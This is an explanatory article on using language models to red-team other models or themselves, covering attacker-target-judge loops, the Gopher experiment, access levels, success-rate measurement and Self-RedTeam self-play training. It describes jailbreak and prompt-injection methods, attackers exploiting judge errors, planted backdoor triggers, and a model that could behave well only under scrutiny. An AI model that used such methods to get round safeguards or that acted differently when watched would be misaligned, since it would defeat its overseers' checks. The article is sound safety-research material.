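# Using language models to red-team themselves: how many prompts, what retraining costs and what access is needed

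## How a model is set to attack another model, or itself

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can measure or fix the failures. The systems here are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, and which now run chatbots and agents that browse the web and write code. Their failures range from insults and leaked personal data to help with weapons. Two common kinds of hostile input are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection plants instructions that override the model's legitimate ones, either in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, or in a lower-priority message.

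For years people wrote the test inputs by hand, and many still do. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that relying on human effort limits both the number and the variety of failures found. Their human-written comparison set contains 2,598 conversation-opening questions, while a language model with a one-line prompt generated half a million. As an example of what testing can miss, they cite Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse before releasing Tay in 2016, but had to withdraw it within 16 hours because users found one that the company had overlooked.

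Small sets of attacks are also poor training material. In *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on a limited set quickly overfits, learning to resist the patterns in that set but remaining vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

### Attacker, target and judge

The alternative is to have a language model write the tests. Perez and colleagues set this up as a loop with three parts. An attacker, which early papers call the red LM, samples a test input x. The target, the model under test, produces an answer y to x. A judge then gives the pair a score r(x, y), for instance the probability that y is offensive. The loop runs thousands of times or more, and the inputs with high scores are the candidate failures. The loop doesn't require access to the internals of the target or the judge, so a tester can replace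 either one.

In the original loop, the attacker could look for any failure of the chosen kind, but later systems often start from a goal. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a component that generates goals. The attacker expands each goal into several candidate attacks, and the judge grades how far the target complied. Also, x does not have to be a single message. OpenAI's attacker can rewrite one search result or one file that the target will encounter during a longer task. An agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

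The judge can be almost anything that returns a score. A few lines of code can check whether an answer contains a social security number. *Reward Integrity* tests whether a target leaks its hidden instructions by looking for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that the answer shares with a reference collection. Vaguer standards, such as compliance with a content policy, usually need a trained classifier or another language model with written grading instructions.

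The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of the requests according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model that graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 answers from one target model, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but translated the request back into English.

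### Four ways to make an attacker

The easiest attacker to set up is an ordinary language model prompted to write test inputs. Perez and colleagues found that a one-sentence prompt was generally enough, and that writing one for a new kind of failure took a few minutes of trial and error. The method works even if most of the inputs are harmless, as long as a few among the thousands make the target model fail.

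Those few inputs can then go back into the prompt as examples. Perez and colleagues inserted five at a time, drawn at random with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's score and the temperature T was 0.1. An input that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. This sampling steers the attacker towards what has worked, while the changing selection of examples keeps some variety.

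Both of these methods leave the attacker's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. The developer can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the attacker further on the inputs that caused failures so that those inputs become more probable. Perez and colleagues made only one pass through these inputs, since more passes would have taught the attacker to repeat them.

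Reinforcement learning goes further and needs no fixed stock of successes. The attacker writes an input, the target answers, the judge scores, and training makes high-scoring inputs more likely the next time. In the notation above, the attacker's distribution over inputs, p, is adjusted to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The expectation E is the average score over the inputs that the attacker writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, p₀, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses an objective of this form, with the attack goal as an extra input. Perez and colleagues used a weighted sum of the same two terms, with −log(1 − r) as the reward, which rises steeply as the judge's score r approaches 1.

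The penalty is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which the attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack that earn reward. With the weakest penalty in the 2022 experiment, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. But a strong penalty keeps the attacker close to a model that seldom causes failures.

Detecting whether an attacker has collapsed requires a measure of diversity, and the common measures capture different things. Self-BLEU counts the word sequences that an input shares with other inputs from the same attacker, so a low score means varied wording, but it treats two paraphrases of one idea as different. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares meanings using SBERT, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences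 mean similar things. This catches paraphrases, but it could still count one trick applied to two topics as two attacks. Wallace and colleagues add a test of what the attacks do, replaying those found against one target on eight others. If the attacks fail to transfer, that suggests the attacker has adapted to particular weaknesses rather than relying on one universal trick.

### What "itself" can mean

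Researchers speak of a model attacking itself in several senses, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the rest.

In the narrowest setup, the model is both attacker and target in a single conversation. Someone asks it for an input that would make it fail, then has it answer that input. The request is still in the context when the model answers, so the answer is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a stranger's message.

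A cleaner arrangement uses the same model as attacker and target but in separate conversations, so the target receives only the finished attack. DeepMind's 2022 experiment did this with its model Gopher, using a different prompt for each role. One of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested goes further by having the target model rephrase the harmful request, answer it and decide whether the answer was a refusal.

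The attacker can also be a fine-tuned copy of the target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, and sets it against targets that include the original Qwen3-8B.

Liu and colleagues train a single model as both attacker and defender (a target being trained to resist attacks), so every update for either role changes the weights that both use. An instruction sets which role the model plays, and each role's private reasoning is hidden from the other. This is a form of self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by playing against each other. Self-play does not require shared weights, and OpenAI's version keeps the attacker separate from the defenders.

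In the loosest sense of self-attack, a model attacks its successor. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used GPT-Red's attacks in training the next model, GPT-5.6. Calling this self-attack is a stretch, but it tests the same idea, that an attacker does better when it is closely related to its target.

### Levels of access

The attacks a tester can try depend on how much access they have to the target. The access levels below combine the classifications in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

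| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Query access (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Queries to a less guarded version | The same, with safety filters off or with a helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training |
| Reasoning traces | Also read the text that the model writes for itself before it answers |
| Token probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated the possible next tokens |
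| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data, possibly without seeing its weights |
| Full parameter access (white-box) | Read and change the weights, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output |

The top row of the table gives the least access and the bottom row the most, but the middle rows are not strictly ordered, since a tester may have reasoning traces without token probabilities or the reverse. Full parameter access includes token probabilities, because anyone with the weights can calculate them, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Commercial services sometimes return probabilities too, but often for only the few most likely tokens, and *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the cut-off varies by provider.

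Papers use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box differently. Charnock and colleagues class access to reasoning traces and helpful-only models as black-box, and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, the usual name for anything between black-box and white-box. Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box access. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, but the attacker often sees the target's token probabilities, which would count as grey-box access under the definitions in both of the other papers.

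### Two meanings of attack success rate

The standard measure in red-teaming is the attack success rate, which can mean two different things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses by the number evaluated, which gives a rate per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues describe the other common definition, the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI's paper uses both definitions.

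Suppose a tester makes 90 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. About 45 of the 4,500 attempts will succeed. The chance that a given scenario produces at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, so around 30 of the 50 scenarios count as successes. The same runs therefore give a success rate of about 1% when counted by attempt and about 60% when counted by scenario.

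This confusion has distorted published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each goal, while the second had only one.

The formula in the example assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, which is rarely true of real attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. It probably overestimates because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail early. The gap between single-attempt and repeated-attempt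 success rates persists in more resistant models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

Errors by the judge enter both measures. If α is the true success rate per attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

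In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. Repeated attempts increase the error. By the arithmetic above, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report failures in about 60% of scenarios after 90 attempts, even if the target never failed.

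### Where opinions divide

One view is that a model is well suited to attacking itself because it is already available, writes fluent inputs, and has the same training as the target, so its attacks may exploit the target's weaknesses. A second view is that attacker and defender should be trained together, since a fixed attacker becomes less effective as the defender improves, and an attacker trained against a fixed defender learns tricks that work only on that defender. A third view is that attacker and defender should be separate models, because a model may miss its own weaknesses, and the refusal training that makes it safe to release may also make it less likely to write attacks.

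The choice of method depends partly on how many prompts it takes to find a failure. If a copy of the target, given a plain prompt, finds failures within a few hundred tries, there is little reason to pay for a trained attacker. Training attacker and defender together means training two models, or one model in both roles, and the cost is justified only if the defender ends up better than cheaper methods would have left it. Anyone with query access can set a model against itself in a fresh conversation, but training one set of weights in both roles requires access to the weights. The attacks a model finds against itself may also differ from those of outsiders, so a defender can learn to resist every attack in its own repertoire and still fail when a person or an unrelated model tries something else.

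## The case for letting the target write its own attacks

The view that a model is well placed to attack itself goes back to DeepMind's 2022 experiment with Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, or weights. Perez and colleagues had Gopher write questions for a chatbot that ran on the same weights, with a hand-written prompt that set it up as an AI assistant. The chatbot had no refusal training, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current products. The argument the researchers drew from the experiment is still used, and a paper from August 2026 proposes building it into training.

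### Gopher against Gopher

The attacker's prompt was a heading for a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1. It did not mention harm or offence. Gopher continued the list, and the researchers cut off each output after its first question mark and kept sampling until they had 500,000 different questions.

The judge was also a Gopher model, a version with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and a score of 0.5 or higher counted as a failure. It was 84.5% accurate on that dataset.

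The judge flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used these failures to build stronger attackers and compared all the methods with the human-written questions in the dataset. The success rates below are per attempt.

| Who wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher 280B, one-line prompt | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
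| Gopher 280B, earlier failures as examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Gopher 280B, fine-tuned on failures | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Gopher 280B, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Gopher 280B, reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Gopher 280B, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |
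| Gopher 7B, one-line prompt | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Gopher 7B, earlier failures as examples | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |

Under the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Under the strong penalty, the attacker's questions were roughly as difficult and varied as those of the paid writers.

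How the attacks worked is better evidence for self-attack than the totals. Based on the researchers' published proportions, about 84% of the offensive replies to Gopher's untrained attacker followed a question that was not itself offensive, compared with about 26% for the human-written questions. Of the 100 noun phrases the researchers listed as most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human dataset.

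The comparison disadvantages the human writers, though, because they wrote their questions for other chatbots and never saw Gopher's replies. A person who could read those replies and adapt might well have done better.

Later attackers show a weaker link between success and repetition. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, but among the trained attackers, those that succeeded more often also produced more varied attacks. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and made training collapse in others. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks were very diverse, even within a single training environment, though they judged this by reading them.

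### Leaks, contact details and bias

After testing for offensive language, the researchers searched the same 500,000 replies for any run of 13 consecutive words that also appeared in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 replies that contained one. In 821 of these, the passage occurred exactly once in the training data, so a text does not have to be widely copied for a model to repeat it. Simply asking for a quotation triggered 106 of the leaks. Other leaks were harder to notice, as when the chatbot was asked about influential books and presented a list from someone's blog as its own favourites.

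For contact details, the researchers changed the subject named in the attacker's prompt and generated 100,000 questions for each kind of detail.

| Detail | Replies containing one | Different details | Of these, found in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| US social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

There was only one match for a home address, and it looked invented. Most of the other details were invented too, but 72 of the phone numbers and 130 of the email addresses occurred exactly once in the training data, and the phone numbers included people's real mobile numbers. About 200 of the phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as suicide prevention and poison control, and the chatbot sometimes gave these out in the wrong context. Of the 32 social security numbers, 31 appeared to be fake and one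 may have been real.

Bias against groups needs a different test, because it may show only across many replies. Gopher generated both the names of groups and question templates with a gap for the name. The researchers put 918 group names into the templates and compared how often the replies were offensive. Among the example templates they published, the rate ranged from 3.9% to 62.2%. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men and white women than about Jains or Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attributed to the wording of its prompt. Gopher's list of groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch. The researchers recommended using the method only to find possible cases of bias for a person to review.

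In the last test, the attacker and chatbot held conversations of up to eight turns each, with 4,000 conversations per method. Under every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Offensive replies were also more likely when earlier replies had been offensive. A test that used only single questions would miss failures of this kind.

### Why the same model might find more

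Perez and colleagues make the central argument in only a few sentences of their 2022 paper. They expect "a large overlap" between the problems a model has and the problems it can find when it attacks itself. In their one example, the attacker asked for the email address of The Federalist, an American online magazine, and the chatbot answered with a real support address that it had memorised.

A model that has memorised an organisation's email address has usually also learned the organisation's name and the kind of text in which the two appear together. Questions sampled from the model will tend to mention names from its training data, and those are the names for which it may have memorised something private. An attacker trained on other text would waste questions on names that aren't in the target's training data and miss some that are.

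The same logic applies to offensive language. One offensive joke that the chatbot repeated appeared 546 times in its training data, so a model trained on that data should also be fairly likely to produce the sort of question that leads up to the joke.

The argument is most persuasive for memorised material, because nobody can list in advance everything a model has memorised. A developer can also check suspected leaks against the training data, which outsiders can't do.

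A separate argument is that a developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger attacker than the model itself. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But these results only support using a strong attacker, which could also be a rival company's equally capable model.

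### What the 2022 experiment left open

Perez and colleagues said they expected the overlap but did not test for it. Their experiment did not include the comparison a test would need, which is an unrelated attacker of similar ability given the same prompt and target.

The closest comparison is with the 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher in the table above. With the same one-line prompt, it made the chatbot fail slightly more often than the full-sized attacker did, and its questions were more varied. When the researchers chose examples for its prompt almost entirely from the worst failures, its success rate rose to 13.4%, close to that of the full-sized attacker after reinforcement learning with the strong penalty. However, 36.1% of its questions were then themselves offensive. This suggests that having the same weights as the target is not a large advantage, since a model one fortieth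 of the size did no worse with the same prompt.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, but it isn't conclusive. The smaller attacker came from the same family as the target, so it may have shared much of what makes a related model useful as an attacker. The researchers also used it only to elicit offensive language, not leaked data or contact details, where the overlap argument is strongest. Gopher was also an easy target, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller attacker would do poorly against a capable model today.

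Other researchers have looked for memorised text without using the target as the attacker. *Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024), for example, relied mainly on Zephyr, a separate 7-billion-parameter model, to probe models built on Llama, OLMo and Falcon. Its design assumes that one model can write prompts that draw memorised text out of another.

The drawback of this overlap is that attacker and target may have the same gaps. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a biased attacker will favour some topics and groups of people over others. To counter this, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions, examined small clusters of failures as well as large ones, and wrote prompts aimed at neglected subjects. A larger sample helps with questions that the attacker rarely writes, but does little for those it would practically never write. Writing prompts about neglected subjects only helps with subjects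 that someone has thought of.

The judge was biased too, flagging 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's replies. In the data used to train the judge, a hostile person always spoke first, so the judge had learned to be more likely to flag the first, third and fifth messages in a conversation. The researchers corrected for this by putting a "Hello" before each question, which moved it to second place, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

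That correction concerned the questions, but errors on the replies would matter more. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, it would produce about 9,800 false alarms among 500,000 replies, more than half of the 18,444 reported failures. The researchers advised having other classifiers or people check what a judge flags when it produces many false alarms.

A judge's errors matter more with reinforcement learning, because training rewards the attacker for whatever the judge flags. The judge rated as offensive 46.3% of the replies that mentioned invisibility, and some of those may have been only mischievous. The attacker that converged on the word "invisible" may have learned to trigger false positives from the judge as well as offensive replies from the chatbot.

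*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that using the target as judge generally worked better for training the attacker than using a standard Qwen3-8B. But if one model writes the attack, answers it and grades the answer, a misunderstanding about what counts as harmful can affect all three steps. In its summary of the 2022 work, DeepMind described the method as one component alongside many other techniques.

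### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Since 2022, researchers have tested a more general form of the overlap argument by asking whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that other models lack. If they do, the target should be able to predict its own failures better than another equally capable model could.

The standard test comes from *Looking Inward* (2024). Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, on the same examples, to predict the first model's behaviour. *Looking Inward* found that the first model predicted consistently better, an advantage that must come from something other than the examples.

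Two later papers also support this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own internal workings did so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them, even when that model was more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behavior in other cases than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. This held for every family tested.

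The most recent paper, however, found no evidence that a model has privileged access to its own behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own and each other's responses when a prompt changed. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

One way to reconcile the findings is to suppose that a model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the target itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research which found that models predict similar models better, and that their advantage in predicting themselves is no larger than this similarity effect would suggest. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* likewise found that explanations improve as the explainer becomes more similar to the target.

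This would mean that a model closely related to the target should red-team it about as well as the target itself, which fits the result with the smaller Gopher. It would also remove the main reason to insist on identical weights, since a developer usually has several closely related versions of any model, including some without refusal training.

Predicting behaviour is also easier than writing an attack. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a way to measure such prediction for safety. A model sees a request, predicts whether it would refuse, and then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. The model is given the request, whereas an attacker has to find one among an enormous number of possible inputs. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a target was better than an outside model at diagnosing why an attack had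 failed, but worse at writing the next one, partly because it refused.

### Training a model to predict its own violations

If a model can't reliably write attacks on itself when asked, training might teach it to. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for self-consistency, proposes this. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, while self-consistency training scores related answers together, for instance by penalizing a model that changes its answer to a factual question when the user states an opinion. One form compares a model's descriptions of its behaviour with the behaviour itself.

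An attack can be treated as such a description, since it amounts to a prediction that a certain input will make the model break a certain rule. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt c, which states a rule and asks for an input that would make the model break it.
2. The model writes a candidate input x.
3. The same model receives x as an ordinary input, without c, and produces an answer y.

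The score is

φ = 1[y violates the rule in c] − 1

where the term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A successful attack therefore scores 0 and a failed one scores −1. Training would raise the average score over many rules and attacks.

This is close to what DeepMind did in 2022, when it trained a copy of Gopher with reinforcement learning and left the chatbot unchanged. In the new proposal, the same weights write the attack and answer it, so the average score can rise either because the attacks improve or because the model becomes easier to break, and both count equally in the formula. An appendix to the paper describes a general technique that would help, in which each update holds one of the two outputs fixed. Here, the developer would have to hold the answering side fixed while training the attacking side.

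The score also does nothing to prevent mode collapse. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency scores with other training objectives or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The 2022 results show that setting such a penalty well matters a great deal.

Attacks found this way could then be used to train the model to refuse or otherwise avoid the violation. Each round of retraining would make some of the model's predictions about itself out of date, so the search would have to start again. Pres and colleagues describe this combination of search and retraining as a scalable loop for finding and fixing failures.

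The paper proposes self-red-teaming but reports no experiment on it, so there is no success rate, cost or comparison with a separate attacker. It does discuss objections to self-consistency training in general. A model might pass a consistency test by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so the paper suggests rewarding helpfulness at the same time. It remains an open question how much ability a model would lose.

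A more serious objection is that training a model to describe itself accurately may give it a stable picture of what it is and how people test it, which it could use to behave well only under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might simply report an intention to deceive. This assumes the training has worked, and they concede in the same appendix that consistency does not guarantee honesty. The problem is acute for self-red-teaming because a model that wrote weak attacks would look robust. The score penalizes weak attacks, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce attacks that the model produces at least occasionally.

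The closest thing to a test involves backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, often a phrase, that someone plants in a model through its training data to make the model misbehave whenever the trigger appears. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with five types of backdoor to state their own triggers. On a scale where 1 means that a model can reliably state its trigger, these models scored between 0.54 and 1.00, while models given only supervised fine-tuning scored at most 0.008. This training can therefore bring out information about a weakness that a model otherwise almost never states.

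A planted trigger is an unusually favourable case because it is specific text that the model saw during training. Most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, and many different wordings can work. One result from the backdoor experiments is closer to this. While searching for its trigger, a model with a backdoor for writing insecure code also proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write insecure code.

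## The case for training attacker and defender together

A model's ordinary weaknesses shift whenever a developer retrains it, unlike a planted trigger, which stays in place until someone removes it. The attacker and defender each tend to overfit to a fixed opponent, so supporters of joint training want to keep training each against the current version of the other.

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' version of this, one model plays both attacker and defender. Developers usually alternate between finding loopholes in a fixed model and retraining it to close them. Self-RedTeam does both in every round and uses the rewards from both roles in the same update.

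### One round of Self-RedTeam

Each round begins with a seed request from a dataset. The 2025 version of the paper used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless seeds resemble the harmful ones. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public government files. The round then goes as follows:

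1. The model receives the seed, together with an instruction to play the attacker.
2. It reasons about how to rewrite the seed. The defender never sees this reasoning.
3. It writes the new request. A harmful seed should become a stealthier request with the same aim, and a harmless seed should become one that looks suspicious but is still innocent.
4. The same model, now with an instruction to play the defender, receives only the rewritten request. It also reasons in private and then replies.
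5. A judge answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
6. The training program turns these answers into a reward for each role and updates the weights.

The game reward has two parts. The defender gains points if its reply is harmless and loses the same number if it is harmful. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for the opposite. The attacker's game reward is always the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, these are the possible outcomes:

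| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Half the seeds are harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. If every training request were harmful, a model that always refused would get the top score each time. With harmless seeds included, the attacker can also succeed by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

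Training also uses two smaller rewards. Both roles earn the first for keeping their reasoning and answer in separate, correctly marked parts. The attacker earns the second if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the seed. Without the second reward, the attacker could drift towards one category and leave the defender with an unbalanced mix of requests.

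With the values in the table, training favours attacks that get past the defender but not past the judge. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge classes it as harmless, and the defender then gives a harmful answer, the attacker scores 0 instead of +2 and loses the bonus for keeping the seed's category.

Since the two game rewards always sum to zero, their total doesn't measure whether the model is improving. The algorithm therefore assigns each role's reward to the text that role wrote. It then standardises the results for each role separately, subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for training a single model on opposite signals. They also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, as in the reinforcement learning objective described earlier.

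Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation, which the game does not reward. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a variant that mixes in supervised training on conversation examples. The 2025 version used 30,000 of these examples, with replies written by the starting model.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. The attacker sends an input x, the defender replies with y, and the judge gives the pair a score s(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more. The attacker tries to push the average score down while the defender tries to push it up:

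min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[s(x, y)]

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other player's stays the same. According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible input. The proof is short and relies on the fact that the defender can always refuse:

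1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but some input x₀ still gets an unsafe reply, which scores −1.
2. An attacker that sent x₀ every time would bring the average score down to −1, the lowest possible.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to a different strategy. The average score must therefore already be −1.
4. But a defender that refused every request would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could gain by switching, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

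This argument is attractive because it doesn't require a list of possible attacks. It covers even inputs that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because if one of them worked, the attacker would do better by sending it.

The guarantee is limited by the judge's accuracy, though. In the theorem, a reply is "safe" if the judge scores it at 0 or above, so a harmful reply that the judge wrongly scores that high counts as safe. Joint training doesn't correct these errors, because the attacker and defender are both trained on the same judge's scores.

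The judge must also score every refusal at 0 or above, or the last step of the proof fails. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic, because the reward models in common use rate both harm and helpfulness, and a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. However, whether the condition holds depends on how many points each part of the score is worth. In the table above, no refusal scores below 0 overall, but refusing a harmless request would if the refusal part were worth more than the harm part.

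The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Suppose some requests have no safe reply that scores better than a refusal, and the attacker sends only those. A defender that refuses everything then can't raise its score by changing, and neither can the attacker, since every input would get the same refusal. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it satisfies the theorem even though the model is useless. Self-RedTeam relies on its harmless seeds to avoid this outcome.

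The proof also assumes that the defender gives one definite reply to each input, whereas deployed models usually sample from many possible replies. For a model that samples, the same reasoning shows only that the average score for each input is at least 0. An input that drew a harmful reply one time in ten and a helpful, safe reply the other nine could have an average of 0.8. If the attacker's other options scored no higher than 0.8, it would gain nothing by using this input, and the weakness could remain after training.

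The largest assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium, since the theorem describes that end point but doesn't show that reinforcement learning gets there. Players who keep adapting to each other can also cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock paper scissors when each player switches to whatever beats the other's last move. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice and present the theorem as motivation for their method. The proof also assumes that each player can change its strategy alone, which two roles that share one set of weights can't fully do.

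### How much self-play helped

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To see whether training both sides matters, they also trained an attacker against a fixed defender and a defender against a fixed collection of attacks.

Given the same 1,000 seeds, the self-play attacker produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, according to SBERT, which compares meanings. The attacks on the fixed defender were scattered at first but later clustered around a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, however different the seeds were. In the 2025 version, only about half of the requests rewritten by the attacker facing the fixed defender still matched their seed's category by the end, so it was often winning by changing the task.

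This comparison changes two things. In self-play, the opponent keeps learning, and the attacker is also trained to defend, using the same weights. Either change could affect the variety of its attacks. An observation by Wallace and colleagues helps separate the two effects, because OpenAI used separate models for the attacker and defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. The observation is reported without figures, but it suggests that the fixed opponent is at least part of the problem.

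The 2025 version of the Self-RedTeam paper gives detailed results for the defenders, though it calls those for four of the five models preliminary. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply to the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest, a public safety benchmark. Each prompt counts once, so these are attack success rates per attempt. "With chat" means the training included the conversation examples.

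| Model | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with chat | Self-play, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% | 25.8% | 17.8% | 28.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% | 13.6% | 7.7% | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal removed | 47.8% | 27.6% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 13.8% |

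Self-play beat training on fixed attacks for every model, with or without the conversation examples. Consistent with the overfitting argument, defenders trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies to those attacks but failed more often on the benchmark than defenders trained through self-play.

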